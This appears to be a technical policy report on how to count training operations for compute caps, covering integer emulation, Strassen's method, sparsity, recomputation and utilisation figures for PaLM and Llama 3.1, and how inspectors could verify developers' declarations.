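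Few developers would train a language model in FP64, but someone could use the scheme to imitate FP16. If a run nominally takes 10^24 operations and all its matrix products go through INT8, the possible totals are:

| Counting rule | Total |
|---|---|
| Operations that the matrix products nominally require | 10^24 |
| Executed operations, all counted equally | 3 × 10^24 |
| Executed operations, weighted by bit length relative to FP16 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
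| Floating-point operations in the matrix products only | about 10^21 |

The last row covers splitting the numbers and reassembling the results. For 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, this takes roughly 14 operations per matrix entry, compared with 16,384 for the product itself.

An H100 is twice as fast in INT8 as in FP16, so three INT8 products take about 1.5 times as long as one FP16 product. With 50% more chip time, a developer could reduce the number of floating-point operations almost a thousandfold. Training directly in INT8 would take even less chip time where it works. A cap that covers only floating-point operations is therefore easy to evade on any chip with fast integer arithmetic.

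### Strassen's method

Fast matrix multiplication reduces the operation count without changing the number format. To multiply two matrices of two rows and two columns, the ordinary method uses 8 multiplications and 4 additions. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7 multiplications. Call the entries of the first matrix a, b (top row) and c, d (bottom row), and those of the second e, f and g, h. The products, with an example that multiplies (1, 2; 3, 4) by (5, 6; 7, 8), are:

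| Product | Example |
|---|---|
| p1 = (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| p2 = (c + d)e | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| p3 = a(f − h) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| p4 = d(g − e) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| p5 = (a + b)h | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| p6 = (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| p7 = (b − d)(g + h) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |

The four entries of the result are then:

- top left: p1 + p4 − p5 + p7 = 19
- top right: p3 + p5 = 22
- bottom left: p2 + p4 = 43
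- bottom right: p1 − p2 + p3 + p6 = 50

This takes 18 additions and subtractions, for a total of 25 operations instead of 12. The method is useful only because the letters can also stand for large blocks of numbers. Multiplying two blocks then takes far more work than adding them. For n-by-n matrices cut into four blocks each, the totals are

ordinary method: 2n³

Strassen's method: 1.75n³ + 4.5n²

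The second total is lower whenever n is above 18. At n = 8,192 the extra additions are only 0.03% of the ordinary total, and the saving is almost exactly one eighth. A program can apply the same trick again to each of the seven block products:

| Times applied | Operations at n = 8,192, relative to the ordinary method |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 76.6% |
| 3 | 67.1% |
| 5 | 51.9% |

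Later improvements have been modest in practice. Shmuel Winograd reduced the 18 additions to 15. For 4×4 matrices, applying Strassen's method twice takes 49 multiplications. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, found a method that works for complex numbers and takes 48, a further saving of 2%. Mathematicians have shown that the work can grow as slowly as about n^2.37, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's method, but the methods that achieve this would save work only on matrices far larger than any in use.

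Developers rarely use Strassen's method for training. Its additions require extra memory traffic and run on slower parts of the chip, which can cancel out the saving. They also reduce accuracy, since the sum of two numbers may need more digits than a narrow format has. But if a cap counted only executed operations, a developer could apply the method three times and train on 49% more data, which might be worth some lost speed.

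### Nominal or executed operations

These examples come down to a choice between two totals. The nominal total is the number of operations that the ordinary method would take, or 2mkn for every matrix product. The executed total is the number the chip carries out. Under a cap of 10^24, a model with 100 billion parameters could train on these amounts of data, ignoring attention's comparisons:

| Method | Tokens allowed, nominal count | Tokens allowed, executed count |
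|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FP16 products | 1.7 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| FP16 imitated with three INT8 products | 1.7 trillion | 0.6 trillion |
| Strassen's method, applied three times | 1.7 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| Three-valued weights on a specialised chip | 1.7 trillion | 2.5 trillion |

In the first three rows the model receives nearly the same numbers from each matrix product, so it should learn about as much per token. This is the main reason to prefer the nominal count, which tracks what the model receives rather than how the software computed it. A developer can also calculate the nominal count before the run and doesn't have to recalculate it when a software update changes the method.

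The nominal count also works for unusual hardware. The American controls in the Federal Register cover analog computers, some of which multiply by passing a voltage through a resistance and add by letting currents combine on a wire. These machines compute a whole row of products in one physical step, so there are no separate executed operations to count, but the nominal count is still 2mkn.

One reason to use the executed count is that inspectors can estimate it without knowing the model's design. To calculate the nominal count, they need the size of every matrix, which a developer could misreport. The executed count also more closely reflects the chips and electricity a run uses.

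The existing texts are inconsistent about whether to count nominal or executed operations. The AI Diffusion Rule was the clearest, since it counted operations "regardless of the implementation", which makes the count nominal. The European Commission's guidelines refer to the "number of operations performed", which suggests an executed count, yet they let developers leave out recomputation and use the nominal 6ND formula.

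For a cap meant to track capability, the nominal count is the better legal unit, with hardware measurements as evidence. But inspectors would have to convert between the two. Chip-hours multiplied by peak throughput normally give an upper bound on the nominal count. If the software applies Strassen's method once, the nominal count for chips running at full speed could exceed that bound by 14%. The developer should therefore log the method used for each kind of matrix product, along with the product's dimensions and number format.

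A nominal rule also needs an exception for fixed transforms. The Hadamard transforms in NVIDIA's four-bit training multiply by a fixed matrix with a regular pattern. For a list of 4,096 numbers, an ordinary matrix product would take 33.6 million operations, while a well-known fast method takes 49,152 additions. Counting 33.6 million operations would make no sense, because nobody would compute the transform that way. Drafters could apply the 2mkn rule wherever both matrices depend on training or on the data, and count fixed transforms by the operations the chip executes.

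## Sparse matrices: counting multiplications by zero

The nominal count of 2mkn includes every entry of both matrices, even the zeros. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so a chip that can locate the zeros can skip those steps. Developers can create zeros by fixing many of a model's parameters at zero and training the rest. A cap therefore has to specify whether multiplications by zero count, and whether it matters if the chip skips them.

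### Two in every four

Recent NVIDIA chips can skip zeros in one fixed pattern. In every group of four neighbouring entries in a row, at least two must be zero. The matrix below fits the pattern. Multiplying it by the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives:

| Row | Non-zero products | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 2) | 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 | 11 |
| (0, 1, 4, 0) | 1 × 2 + 4 × 3 | 14 |
| (5, 0, 2, 0) | 5 × 1 + 2 × 3 | 11 |
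| (0, 6, 0, 1) | 6 × 2 + 1 × 4 | 16 |

The software stores only two entries per group, each with a two-bit label for its position. For the top row it stores 3 and 2, with labels for positions 1 and 4. The chip uses the labels to select only the matching inputs, so it performs 8 multiply-accumulates instead of 16.

The chip finishes the product in half the time, so datasheets list a "with sparsity" peak that is usually twice the dense peak. This figure counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them. An H100 running at its "with sparsity" peak of 1,979 trillion FP16 operations per second performs about 989 trillion.

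| Chip and format | Dense peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Peak "with sparsity" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 989 | 1,979 | 2 |
| H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 3,958 | 2 |
| B200, FP4 | 9,000 | 18,000 | 2 |
| GB300, FP4 (per GPU) | 15,000 | 20,000 | 1.33 |

The GB300 is the exception because NVIDIA raised its dense FP4 speed much more than its sparse one. An inspector who has only a "with sparsity" figure therefore can't always halve it to get the dense peak. The H100's sparse FP16 and dense FP8 peaks are also both listed as 1,979, so an unlabelled 1,979 in a log could be either one.

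Using the wrong column doubles a hardware count. Suppose 500 H100s train an ordinary dense model in BF16 for 40 days at 40% utilisation:

dense peak: 500 × 3.456 × 10^6 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 6.8 × 10^23

"with sparsity" peak: 500 × 3.456 × 10^6 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 1.4 × 10^24

The run is under a cap of 10^24 operations, but the second calculation puts it over the cap. As with number formats, an inspector has to multiply utilisation by the same peak throughput that the developer used to calculate it.

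Sparse parameters can speed up at most two of the three matrix products in training, because the product that calculates corrections doesn't use the parameters. One of the other two transposes the parameter matrix, so its columns must fit the pattern as well as its rows, as they do in the example. At best, these two products each take half as long, so all three together take (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) / 3 = 2/3 of the usual time.

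### Savings on paper

In much of the research on sparse training, the zeros can fall anywhere in a matrix. GPUs can't skip scattered zeros efficiently, so papers commonly report how many operations a method would need if the hardware skipped them all.

*Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* (Lunk, Scott and Bungert, 2026) reports one of the largest savings of this kind. The method gives every parameter a companion number, which training adjusts. The parameter stays at zero until its companion passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a companion of 0.15 gives a parameter of 0, and one of 0.35 gives 0.15. The network starts with 99% of its parameters at zero, and training switches on those the network needs.

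An earlier version of the method updates every companion at every step, so it has to calculate corrections even for the parameters that are zero. The new version updates only the non-zero parameters for 99 steps, then does one full step. If s is the share of a forward pass's operations that involve non-zero parameters, the cost relative to dense training is:

earlier method: (2s + 1) / 3

new method: (99 × 3s + 2s + 1) / 300

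The earlier method always needs at least a third of the operations of dense training, however many parameters are zero. For WideResNet28-10, an image classifier, Lunk and his colleagues report that the earlier method needed 0.38 times as many operations as dense training, and the new one 0.06 times. These figures imply an average s of about 7% and 5.7% respectively. The saving was smaller on two other networks, where the new method needed 0.12 and 0.18 times the dense operations. On WideResNet28-10, both sparse methods reached about 91.7% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for dense training.

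An ordinary GPU program would save none of these operations. It stores the zeros and multiplies by them, so the executed total would be about 1.0 times the dense baseline. Lunk and colleagues did not time WideResNet28-10, but they timed a smaller network, ResNet18, on a laptop processor. The standard version of their method was slightly slower than dense training because the software still calculated all the corrections. Replacing its layers with ones written to skip scattered zeros cut the time by 49%. This is much less than the theoretical saving of 88% for ResNet18 with about 96% zeros, and the special layers run only on CPUs.

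NVIDIA's two-in-four circuits would be little help, because they process two entries in every group of four and so could at best double the chip's speed. If 96% of the entries are zero and the rest are scattered at random, only about one group in 4,000 has more than two non-zero entries. The matrix therefore almost fits the two-in-four pattern, but most of the entries the chip processes would still be zeros.

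Under a rule that counted only non-zero entries, a developer could declare 10^24 operations for a run in which GPUs performed 1.7 × 10^25. Nobody has shown that a large language model can be trained well at this level of sparsity. Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues (2026) tested a related approach in *AC/DC on a Budget*, but their language model had only 124 million parameters, and 80% of the parameters they made sparse were zero.

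### The same method at 13% and at 100%

Sparse-training papers don't agree on which operations to count. RigL, one of the most common methods, keeps a fixed share of the parameters non-zero and periodically moves them to more promising positions. Nittala and colleagues list a published figure for RigL of 0.13 times the dense operation count on an image classifier with 95% zeros. They count their own method's operations in the same way, from the parameters active in each phase, and include the extra passes that choose which parameters to activate. They also state that their software uses full-sized matrices and does not demonstrate a speedup.

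*BARTER* (Sui, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) counts as many operations for RigL as for dense training, 7.09 GFLOP per training image, whether 10% or 70% of RigL's parameters are non-zero. The paper's own method, also called BARTER, removes whole attention heads and channels instead of setting scattered entries to zero, so the matrices become smaller and any chip can multiply them faster.

The published dimensions of their seven-layer image model make it possible to calculate the non-zero count for RigL as well. Each layer has 524,288 parameters, and attention's comparisons add 131,072 multiply-accumulates per token. With 256 tokens per image and six operations for each multiply-accumulate in the forward pass, dense training takes

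(524,288 + 131,072) × 7 × 256 × 6 = 7.05 GFLOP

plus 0.04 for the rest of the model. If only a tenth of the parameters are non-zero, the first number falls to 52,429 but the comparisons stay the same. The total is then about 2.0 GFLOP, ignoring RigL's occasional full steps.

| Training method | Non-zero count, GFLOP per image | Executed count, GFLOP per image | Seconds per epoch on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
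| Dense | 7.1 | 7.1 | 68.45 |
| RigL, 10% non-zero | 2.0 | 7.1 | 68.97 |
| BARTER, 10% of heads and channels | 0.75 | 0.75 | 11.90 |

The running times support the executed count. RigL took slightly longer than dense training, while BARTER was almost six times as fast. On an iPhone, with 30% of the parameters non-zero, RigL saved less than 2% of the time for an epoch and BARTER saved 65%.

The choice of count also determines how much training an equal compute budget allows. In another experiment, Sui and colleagues adapted an already trained model to new images. After 100 epochs with 10% of the parameters, RigL reached 63.2% accuracy and BARTER 61.2%. They then trained BARTER until it had used as many executed operations as RigL, which took 906 epochs and raised its accuracy to 65.7%. If they had counted only non-zero operations, RigL's total would have been less than a fifth as large, and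 BARTER would have had to stop after roughly 160 epochs, when its accuracy might well have been lower than RigL's.

### One comparison, five conventions

A non-zero count also depends on interpretation. Pagkalos and Poirazi (2026) measured how much in *Decoupling the clocks of learning and computing in spiking neural networks*. Neurons in a spiking network communicate through brief pulses and are silent most of the time. Software simulates them in tiny time steps, so most of the values it handles are zeros.

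The standard training method for such a network works backwards through every time step. Pagkalos and Poirazi's method, ChronoProp, counts each neuron's pulses over a longer window and works backwards once per window. To compare the two methods, they counted only operations whose inputs are all non-zero. A sum of q non-zero products, for example, takes q multiplications and q − 1 additions.

With 2,000 time steps, the standard method needed 4.17 times as many operations as ChronoProp. Under four other counting conventions, the ratio ranged from 4.20 to 18.79. The networks and the training were identical in all five cases.

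The one difference between the conventions that Pagkalos and Poirazi spell out is how to charge for a running sum. Suppose a running total has 1,000 non-zero entries, and each time step adds 10 non-zero terms to it:

- Charging for each added term gives 10 operations per step, or 20,000 over 2,000 steps.
- Charging for the whole total gives 1,000 operations per step, or 2 million over 2,000 steps, because an addition counts wherever either of its inputs is non-zero.

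The larger operation count applies only once to a method that updates the total once per window, but 2,000 times to one that updates it at every step. This probably explains part of the spread.

ChronoProp needs fewer operations than the standard method under all five conventions, but the largest of the five ratios is 4.5 times the smallest. On a GPU, the standard method took 2.98 times as long as ChronoProp, which is closest to the lowest ratio. Pagkalos and Poirazi chose to report the convention least favourable to their own method, but a developer under a cap would have a strong incentive to choose the most favourable one.

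The non-zero count in this study also depended on the data. The researchers had to run the trained networks on 10,000 test images to find out which values were zero. Hidden neurons fired 36 to 43 times per second in networks trained with ChronoProp and 262 to 390 times per second in the others, rates that nobody could have calculated from the network's dimensions. If a cap excluded zeros among intermediate results as well as parameters, developers could no longer calculate the total before a run.

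### Three rules on one matrix

The 4-by-4 matrix above shows how the possible rules differ. It has 16 entries, 8 of them non-zero. Each of the three products in training takes 16 multiply-accumulates per token, or 32 operations, if the chip skips nothing.

- Counting all entries gives 3 × 32 = 96 operations, or six per parameter.
- Counting only non-zero entries gives 6 × 8 = 48. This assumes that the developer needs no corrections for the zeros. Calculating those too, in order to decide which zeros to switch on, would raise the total to 16 + 16 + 32 = 64.
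- Counting what the chip executes gives 64 if the chip skips the zeros in the two products that use the parameters, and 96 if it doesn't.

Now move the 4 from the second row to the top row, which becomes (3, 0, 4, 2). The matrix still has 8 non-zero entries, but the top row no longer fits the two-in-four pattern, so the chip has to treat the matrix as dense:

| Rule | Original matrix, zeros skipped | Original matrix, ordinary program | After moving the 4 |
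|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Non-zero entries only | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Executed by the chip | 64 | 96 | 96 |

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Heim and his co-authors recommend counting only non-zero parameters, which gives 48 in every column. They treat zeros like the inactive experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Their recommendation is not the Commission's position.

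Differences in capability are a good argument for excluding multiplications by zero. In Sui and colleagues' experiment, the RigL model with 10% of its parameters non-zero reached 67.0% accuracy, while the dense model reached 73.5%. Counting all entries would give both models the same operation count.

The main objection to leaving out multiplications by zero is that an ordinary program still makes the chips do them, whereas chips do no arithmetic for an inactive expert. The declared total can therefore be far below anything an inspector could measure. For the mirror-descent method it would be 17 times lower, and an inspector couldn't use chip-hours alone to distinguish an honest sparse run from a dense run with a false declaration. The finished model's file wouldn't be enough either. Different parameters can be zero at different points in training, so an inspector would need copies of the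 model saved throughout the run.

For hardware counts with fine-grained patterns such as two in four, Heim and his co-authors say to substitute the corresponding peak, which most readers would take to mean the "with sparsity" figure. That figure includes the skipped multiplications, so on an H100 the hardware count for a matrix product that uses the pattern would be twice the non-zero count. To make the two counts agree, an inspector has to use the dense peak, even though the chip is running in its sparse mode.

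A cap could instead count all entries by default and subtract zeros only where the developer's logs show that the chip skipped them. The original matrix would then count as 64 operations if the logs show that the zeros were skipped, and 96 otherwise. Methods like BARTER would need no special treatment, because their matrices are smaller to begin with.

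## Recomputation and idle hardware: PaLM and Llama 3.1

Chips do arithmetic that has no effect on the model when they multiply by zero and, more commonly, when they recompute intermediate results they had no room to store. They also sit idle for much of a training run. Google's PaLM shows how much recomputation can add to an operation count, and Meta's Llama 3.1 shows how far the count falls below what the chips could have done.

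### Why chips repeat the forward pass

The backward pass needs numbers from the forward pass. Take a model with two layers of one parameter each, 2 and 4. In the forward pass, an input of 3 becomes 3 × 2 = 6 after the first layer and 6 × 4 = 24 after the second. If the error at the end is 0.5, the backward pass computes:

- the correction for the second parameter: 6 × 0.5 = 3
- the error for the first layer: 4 × 0.5 = 2
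- the correction for the first parameter: 3 × 2 = 6

The first line uses the intermediate result 6. The chip must either have kept it since the forward pass or multiply 3 by 2 again.

In a large model, these results need far more memory than one chip has. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, give a formula for the bytes that one layer must store for one text in 16-bit formats:

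tokens × width × (34 + 5 × attention heads × tokens / width)

GPT-3 has 96 layers, 96 attention heads and a width of 12,288. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the bracket is 34 + 80 = 114, which gives 2.9 GB of intermediate results per layer and 275 GB for the whole model. NVIDIA's A100 has 80 GB of memory, part of which must hold parameters. Spreading the layers over many chips helps less than expected, because the chips must process several texts at once to stay busy, each with its own intermediate results.

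With full recomputation, the chips keep only the input to each layer, which takes 4.8 GB instead of 275 GB. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the chips run that layer forward again from its saved input, use the restored results and discard them. Every layer therefore runs forward twice. Per parameter and token, that makes

2 (forward) + 2 (forward again) + 4 (backward) = 8 operations

instead of 6, or a third more. Korthikanti and his colleagues at NVIDIA measured the extra time on one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model. A training step took 19.6 milliseconds without recomputation and 27.2 with it, an increase of 39%. The increase was more than a third because the chips could overlap communication with arithmetic in the backward pass, which made the forward pass a larger share of the time than of the operations.

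As an alternative, Korthikanti and colleagues propose selective recomputation, which repeats only attention's comparisons between tokens. In GPT-3 these comparisons account for 80 of the 114 units in the memory formula, or 70% of the memory, but few of the operations. The paper puts the extra operations at 2.7% for GPT-3 and 1.6% for a 530-billion-parameter model. Both figures seem to be three times too high, because repeating the forward pass through the comparisons adds a third of their total operations, while the published formula for operations adds all of them. The correct figures would be about 0.9% and 0.5%.

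They combined this with a better way of dividing intermediate results among chips. On 2,240 A100s, the 530-billion-parameter model reached an MFU of 54.2%, compared with 42.1% using full recomputation. The chips were no busier than before:

full recomputation: 42.1% × 8/6 = 56% of peak executed

selective recomputation: 54.2% × 1.005 = 54.5% of peak executed

A counter of arithmetic operations would have given nearly the same reading for both, although one version processed 29% more text per day.

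Published speeds can conceal the same difference. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* quotes a formula that NVIDIA engineers used in 2021 to predict training time:

time = 8 × tokens × parameters / (chips × achieved speed per chip)

The 8 means their "achieved speed" includes the repeated work. If a developer reports 150 trillion FLOP/s per chip on that basis, the model requires only 112.5 trillion of those operations each second. An inspector has to ask whether a reported speed includes repeated work before multiplying it by chip-hours.

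### PaLM's two utilisation figures

Google's engineers introduced MFU in 2022 with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that they trained on 6,144 of Google's own TPU v4 chips. Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, the announcement of the model, gives a hardware utilisation (HFU) of 57.8%. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which describes a tool for modelling AI infrastructure, lists this figure beside PaLM's MFU of 46.2%. Both describe the same chips at the same speed, so the peak cancels out of their ratio:

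57.8 / 46.2 = 1.25

The chips that trained PaLM executed 7.5 operations per parameter per token, 1.25 times the 6 that the model required. Recomputing the whole forward pass would have raised that ratio to 1.33, so PaLM's engineers seem to have recomputed about three quarters of each forward pass and stored the results of the rest.

Each chip has a 16-bit peak of 275 trillion FLOP/s, or 1.69 × 10^18 for the cluster. Under a cap of 10^24 operations, the choice of count would have determined how long PaLM could train:

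| What counts | Share of peak | Days to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations the model requires | 46.2% | 14.8 |
| Operations the chips execute | 57.8% | 11.9 |
| Operations the chips could execute at full peak | 100% | 6.9 |

Someone who mistook the 57.8% for an MFU would overstate the model count by 25%.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a dense model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The simple formula gives the total that Meta published:

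6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 3.8 × 10^25

Heim and his co-authors calculated 4.06 × 10^25 with attention included. The published dimensions, 126 layers and a width of 16,384, nearly reproduce their figure. At the usual context of 8,192 tokens, attention's comparisons take 6 × 8,192 × 16,384 × 126 = 101 GFLOP per token, on top of 2,430 for the parameters. For the last 800 billion tokens or so, Meta lengthened the context in stages to 131,072, where the comparisons take 1,624 GFLOP. If all 800 billion had used the longest context, the total would be

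14.8 × 10^12 × 2,531 × 10^9 + 0.8 × 10^12 × 4,054 × 10^9 = 4.07 × 10^25

This is probably slightly too high, because the earlier stages used shorter contexts and Meta blocked comparisons between separate documents. In a benchmark based on the same model, NVIDIA uses a higher figure of 2.17 × 10^16 operations per text. At 8,192 tokens per text, that is 2,649 GFLOP per token, which is consistent with a count that includes comparisons with later tokens.

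Recomputation adds very little to Llama 3.1's operation count. Meta's engineers freed enough memory to train on 8,192-token sequences without recomputation. Even if they repeated every forward pass in the long-context stage, this would have added only about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, or 2.7% of the total.

The chips' full capacity is much higher. Meta reports 30.84 million H100-hours for the model, and at the 16-bit peak these amount to

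30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 = 1.1 × 10^26

| Counting rule | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| With attention | 4.06 × 10^25 | No |
| With attention, if Meta had used full recomputation throughout | 5.4 × 10^25 | No |
| Chip-hours at full 16-bit peak | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Chip-hours at full FP8 peak | 2.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

All five totals exceed the European threshold of 10^25. California's threshold is 10^26, and only the two totals at full peak exceed it.

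The count with attention is 37% of the 16-bit capacity. Meta measured an MFU of 38 to 43%, depending on the number of chips and the context length, but that covers only the time spent training. Sarkar and colleagues call the share of the allotted time that goes into training "goodput" and multiply by it separately. Meta put Llama's above 90%. Using the 41% MFU from the main configuration gives

1.1 × 10^26 × 0.41 × 0.90 = 4.1 × 10^25

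which agrees well with the count. This mainly confirms the chip-hours and the number of tokens, since Meta had to assume the operations per token to calculate the MFU.

### Where the remaining capacity went

Some of the unused capacity is arithmetic that contributes nothing to the finished model, and some is time in which the chips do no arithmetic. The three ways of counting treat these differently:

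| Cause | Model count | Executed operations | Capacity at full peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Padding in half-empty tiles | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Training steps repeated after a crash | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Waiting for data, other chips or a restart | Left out | Left out | Counted |

Crashes cause both repeated work and waiting. In one 54-day period, Llama's training stopped 466 times, or about every three hours, and 419 of the stops were unplanned. After a crash, the chips resume from the last saved copy of the model and repeat the steps since then. If the software had saved a copy every half hour, each crash would have lost 15 minutes of work on average, and the 419 crashes would have wasted 8% of the period. Saving every five minutes would have reduced this to 1.3%. Meta worked on saving more often for this reason, and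 Heim and his co-authors cite an estimate that hardware failures lowered Llama's utilisation by only about 1%. The restarts themselves and planned maintenance, which stopped the training at least once a day, probably explain part of the remaining lost time.

Pipeline gaps are a form of waiting. Meta divided the model's layers among 16 groups of chips, which pass intermediate results along like stations on an assembly line. The last group has nothing to do until the first results arrive, and the first group runs out of work before the last one finishes. Meta gives the ratio of idle to useful time as

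(groups − 1) / (stages per group × batches)

A stage is a set of neighbouring layers, and giving each group several stages shortens the gaps. Eight one-layer stages in each of the 16 groups would make 128 stages, which would fit Llama's 126 layers because Meta removed one layer from each end of the line. On 16,384 chips, with 16 batches of one text each, the gaps would add 15 / (8 × 16) = 12% to the useful time. On 8,192 chips, each line of 16 groups handled 32 texts, which would reduce the gaps to 6%. Based on this difference, MFU should fall from 43% on 8,192 chips to just under 41% on 16,384, and Meta measured 41%.

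Most of the loss occurs within the training steps. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to compute accounting, ranks operations limited by memory speed as the largest cause, ahead of inter-chip communication and pipeline gaps. Rescaling a layer's outputs, for example, takes few operations but requires the chip to move a lot of data. During Llama's training, Meta's engineers also saw throughput vary by 1 to 2% over the day because the chips adjusted their speed in the midday heat.

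### Utilisation in recent systems

More recent utilisation figures are hard to compare because developers divide by different peak speeds. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports benchmarks of NVIDIA's training software on DeepSeek-V3. On 1,024 H100s, FP8 training reached 368 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is 37% of the BF16 peak or 19% of the FP8 peak. On NVIDIA's newer GB300, the software reached 1,233 trillion FLOP/s per chip, against a BF16 peak of 2,500 trillion.

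| System | Chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | H100 | 38–43% | 19–22% |
| DeepSeek-V3, original run, 2024 | H800 | 39% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA benchmark, 2026 | H100 | 37% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA benchmark, 2026 | GB300 | 49% | 25% |
| Beam, pretraining at steady speed, 2026 | B300 | 21% | 10.5% |
| Beam, later stage with 32,000-token contexts, 2026 | B300 | 13.7% | 7% |

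NVIDIA's benchmarks forced the model to send equal numbers of tokens to every expert. Real training is less even, so the same software would probably be somewhat slower in a full run. By contrast, the last figure for Beam understates how much computation the chips did, because, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's engineers left attention's comparisons out of the calculation. These comparisons were about 2% of the operations in pretraining, but longer contexts usually increase their share, and so increase the amount of work left uncounted.

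*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), on software for training mixture-of-experts models, calculates utilisation against the BF16 peak even for 8-bit runs, and specifies that the result is not a utilisation of the FP8 peak. Under a cap, every reported percentage should come with a statement of which peak was used.

### Whether repeated work should count

The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving recomputation out of the count, and the European Commission allows it. The argument for this is that recomputation adds nothing to the model. Korthikanti and colleagues' experiment supports this, since better software removed nearly all the repeated work without changing what the model computed. If every executed operation counted, the total for the same model and data would depend on the software used to train it.

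The amount of training allowed under a cap on executed operations would also depend on the chips' memory. Suppose one developer can store all intermediate results on H200s, while another has to recompute them on H100s, which are equally fast but have less memory. Training the same model, the second developer would reach the cap after three quarters as much data.

The main argument for counting recomputation is that it registers on a meter just as training does, because a repeated forward pass consists of the same multiplications and additions as the original. Enskat and Wiesner note that MFU is less sensitive to recomputation than measurements from a chip's own counters. If the cap is 10^24 operations and the counters show 1.33 × 10^24, the developer may have repeated every forward pass, or may have stored the results and trained on a third more data. To find out which, the inspector would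 have to examine the training code and be sure that the chips had run it.

Ordinary recomputation repeats each forward pass at most once, so it accounts for at most 2 of every 8 operations. A treaty could count all executed operations and let developers deduct the recomputation they can document, up to a quarter of the total. Even a developer who faked all the evidence could then do at most a third more training than the cap allows.

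### Capping capacity instead of operations

A treaty could avoid the problem by limiting the chips' theoretical capacity (number of chips × running time × peak throughput). Inspectors wouldn't have to trust the developer's code, utilisation figures or description of the model. Idle time, repeated work and padding would count towards the limit.

The cost is that developers who use their chips less efficiently could do less training. Suppose the limit is 2.5 × 10^24 operations at the 16-bit peak, so that a developer who uses 40% of it can perform 10^24 required operations:

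| Share of capacity used | Required operations allowed |
|---|---|
| 14%, as in Beam's pretraining, including lost time | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| 37%, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 9.3 × 10^23 |
| 54%, as in NVIDIA's 2022 experiment | 1.4 × 10^24 |

The last developer could do almost four times as much training as the first, whereas counting or ignoring recomputation changes a total by at most a third. A capacity limit would also loosen as software improved. The switch to selective recomputation would have allowed 29% more training on the same chip-hours, and the parties would have had to lower the limit to compensate. They would also have to specify which number format's peak to use.

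The efficiency gap can be large even within one company. Meta's chip-hours for the three sizes of Llama 3.1, with about 15 trillion tokens for the smaller two, give:

| Model | Simple formula | Capacity at 16-bit peak | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 35% |
| 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% |
| 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 14% |

Part of the difference comes from attention, which the simple formula omits and which adds proportionally more operations to small models. The hours may also include training after pretraining. Still, a rule based on capacity would put the 70B model at two and a half times the European threshold of 10^25 operations, although its model count is well below that threshold.

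Capacity therefore works better as a first test, which is how the Frontier Model Forum suggests using it, than as the legal unit. If the chips' capacity in their fastest format exceeds the cap, the developer would have to provide evidence for a lower total. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the records, and lets inspectors reject a claimed deduction without proving it false.

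## Estimating operations from outside the computer

An inspector who can't read the developer's code has to estimate operations from measurements such as the electricity the chips use or the time they spend multiplying. Each measurement suits some counting rules better than others.

### The experiment on two V100s

In 2026 a researcher tested how well such readings reveal the size of a training run. The test machine had two NVIDIA V100s, data-centre chips from 2017, joined by NVIDIA's fast NVLink connection. The estimator could use three signals:

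- the power each chip drew, read twice a second
- the share of time in which each chip's memory interface was active
- the number of bytes the chips sent each other over NVLink

All three signals came from the chips' own sensors and monitoring software, so the estimator was outside the training code but still relied on measurements made inside the machine.

The researcher trained small language models on random tokens in 91 configurations with different widths, depths and context lengths, and kept the 88 in which the chips were busy at least 80% of the time. The reference count came from FlopCounterMode, a tool in the PyTorch training software. It records the shape of every matrix as the program runs and adds 2mkn operations for each product of an m×k matrix and a k×n matrix, however the hardware carries it out. It therefore ignores padding and number format, but it should count a repeated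 forward pass, because the program runs those products twice.

The simplest estimator was linear:

operations = (energy above idle − energy for memory and link traffic − fixed overhead) / energy per operation

Suppose the chips use 300,000 joules above their idle level, and 90,000 of these go to traffic and overhead. At 3 picojoules per operation, the estimate is

210,000 / (3 × 10^−12) = 7 × 10^16 operations

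The researcher fitted the constants on two thirds of the configurations, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Linear, with power, memory and link readings | 15.1% |
| Linear, with power and memory readings | 15.1% |
| Linear, with power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network, with all three signals | 10.4% |

Adding signals made the linear estimator worse. This may be partly because the memory reading shows only how long the memory was active, and the researcher converted that time to bytes by assuming the memory ran at full speed throughout.

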